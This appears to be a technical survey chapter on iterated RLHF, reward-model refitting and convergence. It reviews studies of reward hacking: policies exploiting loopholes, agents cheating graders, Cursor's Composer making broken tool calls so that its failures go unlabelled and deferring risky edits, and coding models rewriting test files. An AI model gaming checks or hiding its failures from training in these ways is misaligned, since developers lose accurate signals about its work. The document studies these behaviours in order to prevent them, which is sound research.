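If Premise 1 is about individual responses, it is true but unhelpful, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. The argument is useful only if correcting one response also corrects many similar ones.

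*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of retraining that keeps chasing new exploits. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to do well under simulated regulations, with a second model scoring the outcomes. Whenever the trained model found a loophole, the system added a rule closing it to a permanent list, and any later answer that broke a listed rule scored zero. Because these rules never lapsed, forgotten corrections could not cause a cycle. When they extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five settings, the highest scores came early, but new loopholes kept accumulating to the end. Many of the later ones were old mechanisms, reworded to comply with the rules against them.

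So the rules had corrected particular wordings, and there are almost unlimited others. Reinforcement learning also contributed. In the main experiments, the model recovered 61% of the amendments that real regulators had made to close loopholes when it was trained with reinforcement learning, against 43% when it was only prompted with the growing list of rules. But two features of the design probably encouraged the policy to chase new exploits. The prompt contained the list of rules, so the policy could write around them, and the reward included a bonus for beating the best score so far. Ordinary RLHF has neither feature. A refitted reward model may also generalise from one padded answer to others better than a written rule does.

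*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly repairs stop helping, using the programs that grade AI agents on 102 command-line tasks. In each round, one model looked for a way to cheat the grader and a second model repaired the grader. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5, then tried to cheat the repaired graders while reading their code.

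| Repair rounds | Cheating attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% |
| 2 | 76.8% |
| 5 | 72.9% |
| 10 | 67.0% |
| 15 | 63.1% |

The gain shrank from about 10 percentage points per round to less than 1. Even at the final rate, reaching zero would take another 80 rounds. The success rate of attempts based on publicly documented exploits fell from 95.4% against the original graders to 5.2% against the final ones, mostly because the researchers had moved the graders into a separate environment before the first round. Known exploits stayed closed while a fresh search kept finding others, which indicates a chase. Reading the code gives the attacker a large advantage, though. Without the code or hints, Opus 5 succeeded only 12.1% of the time at the end. The attackers were also told to cheat, whereas an RLHF policy finds exploits through training.

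The only study here that refitted learned reward models had an encouraging result. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used reinforcement learning to train an attacking policy, rewarding it for responses that the target reward model scored well and a second reward model scored badly. They added about 1,000 of the resulting exploits to the original data as rejected answers, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked again, keeping the earlier exploits in the data. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual.

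We would expect this result from the finite-exploits argument, and two rounds is remarkably few. But the attack searched only for responses that two reward models disagreed on, so it could not find errors that both shared. The result shows only that one search method stopped finding exploits, and the procedure used three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF.

### Exploits that never reach the labels

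Premise 2 can fail even when developers label the policy's own outputs, because some exploits keep outputs from being labeled. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trained its coding model, Composer, on feedback from real users, with a new version as often as every five hours. The training system discarded any example in which the model called a software tool incorrectly. The model learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail the task, which let it avoid the negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

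A second exploit involved edits to users' code, which supplied part of the reward. The model learned to ask clarifying questions and put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Through monitoring, the developers noticed that it was editing less, and they changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues don't claim that the first repair led to the second exploit, so this is not clear evidence of chasing. But both exploits removed likely failures from the graded data, so repeated refitting on that data would not have revealed them.

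Other exploits go unlabelled because the policy hardly ever reaches them. In a simulation with a gold reward model, Bukharin and colleagues trained an ordinary policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Only 1.3% of its test responses scored above average on the trained reward model while falling in the gold model's bottom 5%. The attacking policy produced such responses on every test prompt. Ordinary retraining would therefore correct few of these errors. They do no harm as long as the policy doesn't reach them, but they may appear for the first time if a developer later trains for longer or lowers λ.

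### Labels that miss the exploit

Premise 3 fails when labellers reward the exploit, as Ziegler and colleagues' labellers did with copying. The share of exploits caught can vary widely with the labeller. Bukharin and colleagues' human judges confirmed that 83% of attacks on the reward model Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward succeeded, meaning that the reward model preferred the worse answer. Among language models used as judges, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71% and Llama 405B only 24%. A developer who used Llama 405B as the labeller would leave most of these errors in place and might mistake the small number of errors found for convergence.

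Using the policy to check itself works little better. When Liu and colleagues asked their trained model to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged 37% on average and tended to miss those that relied on procedural ambiguity.

### Repairs that cause new errors

Premise 4 conflicts most clearly with the evidence. Zeng and colleagues accepted a repair only after a review, a replay of known honest solutions and a fresh honest attempt at the task. Dropping these checks lowered Opus 5's final rate of successful cheating slightly further, from 63.1% to 57.5%, but partly because the unchecked repairs also rejected good work. Opus 5's success rate on honest attempts fell from 91.2% to 71.2%.

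In the three-exploit example, this kind of damage changes where the loop ends. Suppose that lowering the score of padding by 1.1 also lowers the score of honest answers by 0.7, to 0.3, because both tend to be long. After the developer repairs flattery and formatting, padding has the highest score, 0.4, which is its true utility. The policy pads, the new labels match the score, and the loop settles. No exploits remain, but the policy gives answers worth 0.4 when it could give answers worth 1.0. It never returns to honest answers, just as it never uses the underrated responses in "Stable reward models and the best reward model".

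Adding too many exploits to the training data can also do harm. Bukharin and colleagues got their best policies by adding about 1,000 and worse ones by adding more, which they tentatively attribute to overfitting, since the exploits were not very varied. Retraining from scratch may introduce new weaknesses. The three leading reward models they attacked failed in different ways: one overrated responses that repeated the prompt, another overrated long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third overrated text without punctuation. Exploits of one model rarely worked on another. Those models differed far more than two successive refits would, so this is only suggestive evidence about retraining.

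In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that five strong reward models still favoured length, flattery and overconfidence, despite earlier work on all three. They also found new biases toward the style of particular models and the order of the answers. Adjusting the reward models' internal representations, using little labelled data, reduced the targeted biases without making the models less accurate overall. The method suits simple biases that arise from accidental correlations in the data, and they classify other failures as resistant to it. Their findings also suggest that publishing a fix for an exploit does not remove it from the next generation of reward models.

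In the worst case, retraining the reward model strengthens the error that the policy exploits. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse (see "Policies that anticipate the next retraining").

### When a new exploit follows a repair

A repair may not be the cause of a new exploit that follows it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes two models trained on coding problems with a test file they could edit, and nobody repaired anything during training. At first the models rewrote the tests, but mostly failed because their own solutions could not pass the rewritten versions. They then tried to solve the problems properly. When that earned little reward, they went back to rewriting the tests in a different way. Both models went through these three phases in all five random seeds. If a developer had patched the grader during the second phase, the return to rewriting tests would have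 looked like a response to the patch.

Stable training after a repair is equally hard to interpret. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that, in an early run, policies copied leaked reference solutions in 12% of all attempts on one set of coding tasks and in 43% of the attempts that earned reward. The developers removed the leaks and protected the test files. They separately tightened a lenient grader that had contributed to repeated collapses in reward on another set of tasks, and training then stayed stable from step 170 to step 270. The collapse did not recur during those 100 steps, but a policy that had found a new exploit could also earn a steady reward. To isolate the effect of a repair, a developer needs a second run from the same checkpoint with the old grader, and an independent check of the outputs from both runs.

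## Keeping old data and resetting the policy

In the three-exploit example, the loop that refitted on only the latest outputs alternated between padding and flattery forever, while the loop that kept its earlier corrections reached the honest answer in round 4. In every round of iterated RLHF, developers decide what to do with old labels, which of the reward models trained so far to use, and which version of the policy to start training from.

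### Three decisions in each round

Wolf and colleagues list the options for retraining. A developer can fit the new reward model to the latest round's comparisons, to every comparison so far, or to a fixed-size sample from all rounds. The policy can then train against the newest reward model, against the average or the minimum of all the reward models' scores, or against a single network made by averaging their parameters. Policy training can start from the original fine-tuned model, as Bai and colleagues did, from the previous round's policy, or from a blend of that policy and the model it was trained from.

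The convergence theorem covers retraining that uses only the latest comparisons and the newest reward model and restarts the policy from the same fine-tuned model each round, because this combination matches repeated risk minimisation. As noted in "Stable reward models and the best reward model", the match fails if labels are pooled across rounds, because the next reward model then depends on earlier rounds too, or if training continues from the last policy, because the next policy then does.

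### Old labels and overshoot

At λ = 1 the quadratic example never settles when each refit uses only the latest output. Suppose the developer instead fits φ to all the outputs so far by least squares. The refit becomes

φ_next = Σ yᵢ²(2 − yᵢ) / Σ yᵢ²

which averages the slopes 2 − yᵢ that the individual rounds would have given, with weights yᵢ². Since λ = 1, the policy's output y equals φ, so each number below is both the slope of the reward model and the amount of detail in the answers.

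| Round | Latest round only | Last two rounds | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.39 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.93 |

In round 3, the pooled refit uses two outputs, 0.5 and 1.5, whose best-fitting slopes are 1.5 and 0.5. The output of 1.5, the more detailed answer, has nine times the weight, so the pooled slope is 0.6. Every later output is below 1 and has a best-fitting slope above 1, so the pooled slope rises slowly towards the stable value. True utility reaches 0.98 in round 6, compared with 0.75 in every round of the cycle.

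Pooling the last two rounds also ends the cycle, but less smoothly. A window of n rounds shrinks small deviations from the stable point whenever λ is above 1/n, so a developer with a weak penalty needs a long window. Larger deviations can still grow because of the uneven weights. With λ = 0.8 and a start at φ = 0.5, pooling two rounds produces wider and wider swings, while pooling all rounds converges to 0.889.

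Like the partial updates in "When repeated retraining converges", old labels reduce overshoot but can't stop a runaway in one direction. Keeping them doesn't move the stable point either. At λ = 1/2 the stable output is y = 4/3, which is past the utility peak, and full rounds of retraining on only the latest data can't settle there. When all labels are kept and the loop starts at φ = 0.5, the output swings twice, climbs past the peak in round 8 and approaches 4/3, so here keeping old data lets the loop settle at an overoptimised point.

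Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, study refits on weighted mixtures of earlier rounds' data in general. They prove that such refits have the same stable points as refits on the latest data. Like Mofakhami and colleagues, they measure changes in a model's predictions instead of its parameters. Their condition for convergence uses a feedback strength

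ρ = √ε · M / γ

where ε is the sensitivity of the data to the predictions, M is the steepest slope of the loss in the prediction and γ is its curvature. Refitting on the latest data converges if ρ is below 1, and for ρ above 1 they construct a problem on which it fails. An equal mixture of the last two rounds converges if ρ is below 2/√3, or about 1.155. They have proofs for longer windows too, but two rounds give the best guarantee so far.

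They also bound the benefit of keeping old data. On their hardest problems, refitting on only the latest data multiplies the distance to the stable point by ρ each round, and no mixture of old rounds can bring that factor below about 0.42ρ. In a simulation of credit scoring, training on a window of the last two rounds instead of one nearly halved the change in a model's loss when applicants reacted to it. Longer windows reduced the change further, but by smaller amounts, and half the history worked about as well as all of it. The time and memory needed for a refit grow in proportion to the window's length.

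The 1.155 guarantee applies only loosely to RLHF. It assumes that no deployed model makes any kind of data point much rarer than in the base data, but a fully optimised policy at λ = 0.1 can make a response thousands of times rarer.

That assumption also explains why, in the three-exploit example, the loop that keeps its corrections has a stable point and the latest-only loop does not, although Khorsandi and colleagues prove that the two kinds of refit have the same stable points. They assume that every kind of data point appears in every round, so the latest data determine all the predictions. In the example, the policy writes one kind of answer at a time, so the latest data contain no information about the others. Old labels supply that information as well as reducing overshoot. For a large reward model, supplying the information is probably the more important benefit because, as Hardt's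 result implies, a flexible reward model with comparisons on every kind of response should overshoot little.

### Stability on average

In online learning, refitting on all past data is called follow-the-leader, where the leader is the model with the best record so far, not a Stackelberg leader. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, use this connection to online learning to prove a guarantee that requires no condition on the response map.

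Farina and Perdomo's argument uses regret, the total loss of the models a developer deployed minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. If the loss is strongly convex, the regret of follow-the-leader over T rounds grows only as fast as log T, so the average regret shrinks to zero. They show that a random draw from the T refits is then approximately stable. On average over the draws, no fixed model's loss on the resulting data is lower than the drawn model's by more than the average regret. This holds even when a tiny change in φ shifts the data abruptly, as it can when λ is very small.

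In Perdomo and colleagues' example with a jump at one half, retraining on only the latest outcome makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1. Fitting to all the outcomes so far instead gives predictions of 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43, which approach one half. When retraining on only the latest data produces a cycle, a fixed model would generally have had a lower error on the same data. In the quadratic example at λ = 1, the two reward models in the cycle have an average squared error of 1.25 on the outputs of the policies trained against them, while a fixed φ = 0.6 would have an error of 0.11 on the same outputs.

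The guarantee is of limited use to an RLHF developer. Individual reward models in the mixture can keep rewarding different exploits, as long as no single model would have fitted the labels better overall. The proof for follow-the-leader also requires a strongly convex loss, which reward networks don't have. And a stable mixture, like a stable model, can still lead to poor answers.

### Continuing from the last policy

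Restarting the policy in each round discards the computation that went into the last one, so developers have a reason to continue from where they stopped. Performative prediction then needs a response that depends on history. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace D(φ) with a transition

d_next = Tr(d; φ)

where d is the present data distribution. Their examples are about people, such as loan applicants who start from the habits they formed under the bank's previous rules. In RLHF, d would be the last policy's outputs, and Tr would be a round of training that starts from that policy and uses the reward model φ. A stable pair (d, φ) is one in which training against φ leaves the outputs d unchanged and refitting on d leaves φ unchanged. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the setting as a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement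 learning, with the data distribution as the state and the choice of model as the action.

Brown and colleagues assume that the next distribution moves by at most ε per unit change in φ, plus at most ε per unit change in the present distribution. Repeated risk minimisation then converges if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1, which is stricter than the condition ε < γ/β for a response without history. They show with an example that the difference is real. The model predicts an outcome d under squared error, so each refit sets φ = d, and β/γ = 1. Without history, let the outcome be 1 + εφ. With ε = 0.6, retraining converges to 2.5. With history, let it be 1 + εd + εφ, which gives

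φ_next = 1 + 1.2φ

and from φ = 1 the sequence runs 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and upward without limit. History strengthens the feedback because the effect of each deployment carries over into the next. If the developer kept a single φ in place, the outcome would settle at (1 + 0.6φ)/0.4, which changes by 1.5 per unit of φ instead of 0.6.

In the quadratic example, suppose that each round's penalty measures movement from that round's starting point, y_prev. The policy then maximises φy − (λ/2)(y − y_prev)² and moves to y_prev + φ/λ. Suppose also that λ = 2, the policy starts at y = 0 with φ = 2, and each refit uses only the latest output.

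| Round | y, policy continues | True utility | y, policy restarts | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.86 |
| Limit | 2 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.889 |

Both loops converge and end with a reward model that is accurate on the policy's outputs. But any positive slope in the reward model pushes the continuing policy further, so it stops only when the slope is zero, and by then its answers are so long that they are worthless. Brown and colleagues' condition fails here because the previous output carries over in full. Keeping all the old labels makes the drift worse, because the early labels record that detail helped and so keep the slope positive for longer. In round 7, y reaches 2.23, where utility is −0.52.

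The damage depends on which model the penalty measures distance from. If that is always the original fine-tuned model, a fully trained policy ends at φ/λ wherever it started, so continuing and restarting give the same result. With this penalty, continuing can even help if training stops short of φ/λ. At λ = 1, for example, a policy that covers half the distance to φ/λ in each round goes straight to the stable output, y = 1, and stays there, whereas a fully trained one cycles.

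Brown and colleagues also analyse a slower schedule, in which the institution retrains only after the population has stopped reacting to the current model. They extended Perdomo and colleagues' credit-scoring simulation to three groups of applicants, the second and third of which adapt to a new classifier one and two rounds late. Retraining every round converged in fewer rounds, but in two of their three settings waiting for the slower groups took fewer retrainings. For RLHF, where each refit requires new labels, the number of refits may matter more than the number of rounds. But waiting is useful only if the policy stops changing when trained against a frozen reward model, and the continuing policy in the table never does.

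### Wolf and colleagues' experiment

Wolf and colleagues tested the three decisions on small language models, using prompts from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of 52,000 instructions for simulating human feedback. The policy was a model with about 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open research models. The reward models had 70 million parameters in the main runs and 160 million in others, and the gold reward model had 7 billion.

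In each round, the policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the gold model picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new reward model on these labels, starting from the same checkpoint each time, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with the trained reward model and the gold model. They ran each configuration for four rounds with eight random seeds, except the one that matches repeated risk minimisation, which had only four seeds because they ran short of computing power. Each seed's run took about 35 hours on one GPU, and scoring its outputs with the gold model took another 18 hours.

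In the first round, the policy's gold score collapsed and became negative when its KL divergence from the fine-tuned model exceeded about 200 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural). The penalty did little to prevent this, since at λ = 0.0001 a divergence of 200 nats reduces the reward by only 0.02 points. By the fourth round, with the policy restarting each time, gold scores stayed positive at these divergences whichever labels the developer kept.

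Keeping all the labels did best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and a fixed-size sample from all rounds did slightly better than the latest labels alone. This ranking was already visible in the second round. Allowing the sample to include the same prompt more than once made little difference.

This comparison mixes the effect of keeping old labels with the effect of having more data. With all labels kept, the fourth reward model learned from 4,000 comparisons, but with the latest labels or a sample it learned from only 1,000. Wolf and colleagues connect the result to Gao and colleagues' finding that more data reduces overoptimisation. The sample is the fairer test of whether old labels help at a fixed dataset size, and its advantage over the latest labels was small. For a developer's budget, however, the comparison with all labels kept is fair, because new labels cost money and old ones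 are already paid for. Keeping the old labels adds only training time, which grows with every round.

Combining reward models helped less. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or the parameters of all the reward models worked about as well as using the newest one, apart from some differences at middle distances. With the 160-million-parameter models, using the average or the lowest score improved results considerably, and by round four they were close to those from keeping all the data. A developer can get some of the benefit of old labels without retraining on them, but has to run every old reward model during policy training.

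The most serious failures came from continuing the policy from the previous round. The continued policy overoptimised again in round two, and its average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. A configuration that sampled labels the same way but restarted from the fine-tuned model improved in every round. Only the starting point differed, so this is good evidence for restarting, at least with 6,000 steps of training and almost no penalty. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs after long training, which left later rounds little to learn from.

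Blending the previous policy's parameters with those it started from gave steady improvement on average, but seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover. Blending worked much better with the larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suspect that it would match or overtake restarting after more rounds. That is plausible, since a restarted policy has to make all its progress again within one round of training, but four rounds were too few to test it.

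### Flattening gains and stable points

Most of Wolf and colleagues' methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in the fourth. The measurements don't show whether this flattening means the reward model was approaching a stable point, in the sense of the convergence theorem. The researchers tracked the trained and gold scores, the KL divergence, and the maximum mean discrepancy (a distance between two distributions) between the standardised scores of each reward model and those of the gold model. None of these measures how far the reward model moved from one round to the next, either in its parameters or in its scores on a common set of answers.

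Gains would shrink near a stable point, but they would also shrink in any loop that improves a score with an upper limit, when a 70-million-parameter reward model has learned as much as it can from a 7-billion-parameter one, or when the policy gets the same 6,000 steps in every round. The policy can keep changing even while the gold score stays flat. In the quadratic cycle at λ = 1, for example, the answers alternate between too little detail and too much while true utility stays at exactly 0.75. Averaging over seeds would make such movement even harder to see if some seeds were at one end of the cycle while others were at the other.

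A more direct check would be to store a fixed set of answers from several rounds, score it with each successive reward model and see whether the changes shrink. The developer would also need to train the reward model twice on the same labels with different random seeds, to learn how much its scores move through training noise alone. Old outputs are useful for this check even in a loop that doesn't reuse them for training. (Gauthier and colleagues' tests of a replay buffer, which mixes old outputs into the refits, come up in "Policies that anticipate the next retraining".)

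### Reweighting old labels

A developer who can't afford new labels in every round can try to make the old ones resemble labels on the current policy's outputs. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this with importance weighting, a standard method for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. If the base policy π₁ wrote a pair of responses y₀ and y₁, and the current policy is π_i, the pair's loss gets the weight

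w = π_i(y₀ | x) · π_i(y₁ | x) / (π₁(y₀ | x) · π₁(y₁ | x))

The preference label cancels in the ratio because the labeller would judge a pair of responses the same way whichever policy generated it. A pair that the current policy would generate ten times as often as the old policy counts ten times as much.

The correction matters when the reward model can't represent the true utility everywhere. In the quadratic example, a single slope fitted to answers near y = 0 is about 2, while one fitted to answers near y = 1 is about 1. With unlimited labels on the base policy's outputs, ordinary fitting finds the best reward model for the base policy, which is generally not the best one for the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the weighted fit approaches the best one for the current policy as the number of labels grows. They warn that this doesn't guarantee an optimal policy.

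In principle the weights should change after every policy update, so the reward model would need refitting each time. Ackermann and colleagues instead refit it after a fixed number of updates and then continue training. They report better final policies than ordinary RLHF on summarisation and on AlpacaFarm's chatbot task, and better results than two related methods that adjust the training data or the loss.

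The method imitates a refit on the current policy's outputs, so with exact weights it would behave like retraining on the latest data and carry the same risk of overshoot. It also only reweights existing labelled pairs, so it can't discover an exploit that none of them contains, even though language models give every response some probability and so satisfy the method's formal requirement.

Large weights are the practical difficulty. In Ackermann and colleagues' error bound, the error grows in proportion to the largest weight, so a largest weight of 100 requires 10,000 times as many labels as a largest weight of 1 for the same guarantee. Suppose the base and current policies' responses follow normal distributions with the same spread but different means. By the usual measure of effective sample size, n weighted pairs are then worth n·e^(−4·KL) ordinary ones. At a KL divergence of 1 nat, 1,000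 weighted pairs are worth about 18 ordinary ones, and at 2 nats, less than one. Wolf and colleagues' policies moved by a KL divergence of as much as 200 nats.

One remedy that Ackermann and colleagues describe is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which reduces variance but introduces bias. In the normal example, taking the square root at 2 nats raises the effective sample size of 1,000 pairs to about 135, but the fit is then for a policy only half as far from the base as the real one.

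Recent labels need much less correction. If the current policy is 2 nats from the base, its mean has moved by two standard deviations. A previous policy whose mean had moved by 1.5 standard deviations would be 0.125 nats from the current one, and 1,000 pairs from it would be about as useful as 600 from the current policy.

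## Policies that anticipate the next retraining

Keeping old labels, restarting the policy and reweighting comparisons all change the reward model's data or the policy's starting point, but the policy still trains as if its current reward model will never change. Training could instead account for how the policy's outputs will change the reward model at the next refit. Gauthier and colleagues, who analyse the policy-first game described in "Who moves first: the reward model or the policy", derive the objective for such training. They argue that iterated RLHF goes wrong because it ignores this effect. Whether accounting for the refit helps users depends on the strength of the KL penalty and how honest the labels are.

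### The steering term

Let φ*(θ) be the reward model's best fit to the outputs of the policy π_θ. A policy whose training accounts for the refit maximises

F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ))

where J is the KL-penalised reward. Since θ appears twice, the chain rule gives two terms:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

When the policy's objective accounts for the next retraining of the reward model, its gradient has two terms. The first is the ordinary policy gradient, which holds the reward model fixed. The second is the parameter-steering term, which ordinary RLHF omits. It multiplies the effect of the reward model's parameters φ on the policy's reward by the effect of the policy's parameters θ on φ.

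To find dφ*/dθ, Gauthier and colleagues use the fact that a loss has zero gradient at its minimum. That gradient, ∂L/∂φ, stays at zero as θ changes and φ* follows, so its total derivative with respect to θ is also zero. Solving for dφ*/dθ gives

dφ*/dθ = −H⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂φ∂θ

where H is the Hessian of the reward model's loss. The formula needs an invertible H, which strong convexity guarantees and which neural reward models don't (see "When repeated retraining converges").

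In the quadratic example, the refit sets φ* = 2 − y, so dφ*/dy is −1, and ∂J/∂φ is y. The steering term is the product of these, −y. After a refit, the ordinary gradient is 2 − y − λy, and adding the steering term gives 2 − 2y − λy.

For a language model, influence functions make the steering term easier to interpret. These come from robust statistics and measure how the best-fit parameters would move if one training example counted slightly more:

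I(x, y) = −H⁻¹ ∇_φ ℓ(x, y; φ*)

Here ℓ is the reward model's loss on that response. Gauthier and colleagues prove that dφ*/dθ is the average, over the policy's responses, of I(x, y) multiplied by ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x), the direction in θ that makes the response more likely. The ordinary policy gradient has the same form, with the reward in place of the influence. The two terms therefore merge into an ordinary policy gradient against a different reward, the effective reward:

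r̃(x, y) = r_φ*(x, y) + ⟨ḡ, I(x, y)⟩

The vector ḡ is the average of ∇_φ r over the policy's responses, so changing φ in that direction raises the policy's average score. A response gets a bonus if labelling it would move the reward model in that direction, and a penalty if labelling it would move the reward model the opposite way.

With squared error, the loss gradient is (r − U)∇_φ r, which gives

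r̃ = r − k · (r − U), with k = ḡᵀ H⁻¹ ∇_φ r(x, y)

When k is positive, foresight lowers the reward for overrated responses and raises it for underrated ones, so Gauthier and colleagues call the foresighted policy self-correcting.

If the reward model is linear in its parameters, includes a constant term and has no weight penalty, we can calculate k exactly. H is then the average of ∇_φ r ∇_φ rᵀ, and multiplying H by the vector that picks out the constant term gives ḡ. So H⁻¹ḡ is that vector, k is 1 for every response, and the effective reward is U. The objective no longer depends on the reward model, and the policy trains on what labellers would report about each response.

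More generally, if the refitted reward model matches truthful labels on average over the policy's outputs, then F is the average of U minus the KL penalty. This holds even if the reward model is too simple to score each response correctly.

Comparison labels complicate this because they determine only differences in score. Gauthier and colleagues extend the derivation to Bradley–Terry labels by comparing each policy response with one from the reference policy. But the policy's objective still contains the raw score, so a foresighted policy could gain by steering the reward model to score everything higher, including the reference responses. Subtracting the reference policy's average score would remove that incentive.

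### When foresight raises true utility

In the quadratic example, the short-sighted loop has its stable point at y = 2/(1 + λ) and the foresighted policy settles at y = 2/(2 + λ). True utility peaks at y = 1.

| λ | Short-sighted y | True utility | Foresighted y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.818 | 0.331 | 0.952 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 1.333 | 0.889 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.889 |
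| 2 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Anticipating the next retraining raises true utility when λ is below about 0.618 and lowers it when λ is above that. As in the earlier comparison of who commits first, restraint can help only a policy that would otherwise overshoot the peak of true utility.

The short-sighted results in the first two rows assume small policy steps between refits, because full rounds of retraining diverge when λ is below 1.

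A developer with a weak penalty can strengthen it, which is simpler than using foresight. The steering term −y has the same form as the slope of the penalty, −λy, so adding it has the same effect on the resting point as raising λ by 1. A short-sighted policy that has λ = 1 and moves in small steps reaches the peak. A tuned KL penalty is therefore an obvious baseline for any foresighted method.

Foresight can do more than a uniform penalty can when the reward model overrates some responses and not others. In the example from "Stable reward models and the best reward model", half the prompts call for detail, half don't, and the reward model has a single slope for both. At λ = 2, the short-sighted policy puts 0.2 units of detail in every answer, and average utility is 0.08. A foresighted policy puts about 0.52 units in the answers that need detail and 0.11 in the others, and average utility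 rises to 0.33. It still adds some unwanted detail because the single slope rewards detail on every prompt. If the reward model also has a constant term, the unwanted detail disappears.

### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues define alignment collapse as the failure of short-sighted training to reach the policy-first equilibrium, which they call "true" and "safe". The quadratic example at λ = 2 meets this definition, even though short-sighted training leaves users better off there than the equilibrium would.

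They also describe a mechanism in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting outputs reinforces them. In an appendix, by contrast, the refit corrects the exploited error, but the policy has already moved to other responses that the reward model misjudges. This is exploit chasing, which can happen without any error growing stronger.

The formal result concerns a linear reward model r_w(y) = w·y, where a response y is a list of numbers. True utility is a bell-shaped function of y that peaks at a target point. In each round, the policy maximises the current reward minus a penalty of (λ/2)‖y‖², which gives y = w/λ. The reward model then takes one gradient step on the squared error for that single output.

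An error on one output can only move w along the direction of that output, and the output points the same way as w. So w grows or shrinks but never turns, and every later output lies on the line that the starting weights happened to set. Gauthier and colleagues prove that the loop then settles at a suboptimal point, under three main conditions:

- the penalty and weight decay are weak enough that the outputs keep moving outward at least until they pass the point on the line nearest the target
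- the reward model's learning rate is small
- the first output lies closer to the origin than the stable point

The loop settles beyond the point on the line nearest the target, so its utility is lower than the best available on the line. Even that best point is worse than the target unless the line passes through the target.

Apart from a small effect of weight decay, the stable point is where λ‖y‖² equals U(y), so the reward model scores its own policy's output correctly. As in the quadratic example, this stable point is accurate but overoptimised, and the condition on the penalty corresponds to λ < 1 in that example. With a stronger penalty, the loop would stop short of the nearest point.

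The paper's linear simulation shows how much utility is lost to each failure. Each response has 50 numbers, of which three matter and 47 are noise. Utility at the target is 10. The starting weights are about 1 on the three useful numbers and small random values on the rest. For typical weights of this kind, utility is about 6.0 at the best point on the line and about 3.9 at the formal result's stable point. A policy with exact foresight would reach about 9.96, because it can turn toward the target. Early on, when an output is worth more than the reward model predicted, the update lengthens the whole of w. Retraining then reinforces the error in the sense that the useless numbers gain weight along with the useful ones.

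### Two approximations

Foresighted policy optimisation (FPO) multiplies the steering term by a strength c, which the developer chooses, and adds it to the ordinary objective. The exact term cannot be computed for a large model, because it requires inverting an enormous Hessian and knowing the true utility of each response.

The relaxed version of FPO replaces H with the identity matrix, ḡ with the gradient of the response's own score, and the best-fit parameters with the current ones. With squared error, the correction becomes

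−c · (r − U) · ‖∇_φ r‖²

which charges the policy for overrated responses in proportion to how easily training changes their scores. To test the first replacement, Gauthier and colleagues compared policy gradients computed with and without the inverse Hessian in a small neural network. The mean cosine similarity was 0.956, and it exceeded 0.9 at 93% of checkpoints. The other two replacements didn't get a similar test.

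The relaxed version still contains U, and a developer who knew U could train the policy on it directly. In the linear simulation, c is 0.1 and ‖∇_φ r‖² is ‖y‖², which is 12 at the target. The reward plus the correction therefore equals 1.2U − 0.2r at the target, so near it the policy is in effect training on true utility. The relaxed version's success in this simulation shows that the correction moves the policy in the right direction, but gives little evidence of what foresight could achieve without U.

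The lookahead version does not use U. If the reward model takes a gradient step of size η on a response, the score of that response changes by about −η(r − U)‖∇_φ r‖², which is proportional to the relaxed correction. Gauthier and colleagues therefore estimate the correction from the change in a response's score between the last two versions of the reward model, r_φt − r_φt−1. They also apply this estimate to new responses, where the derivation holds only approximately. The policy then favours answers whose scores have just risen and avoids those whose scores have just fallen.

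Unlike the exact term, this estimate is zero for every response once the reward model stops changing, because successive versions then agree. The lookahead version therefore has exactly the same stable points as short-sighted training, and can only change the path toward them.

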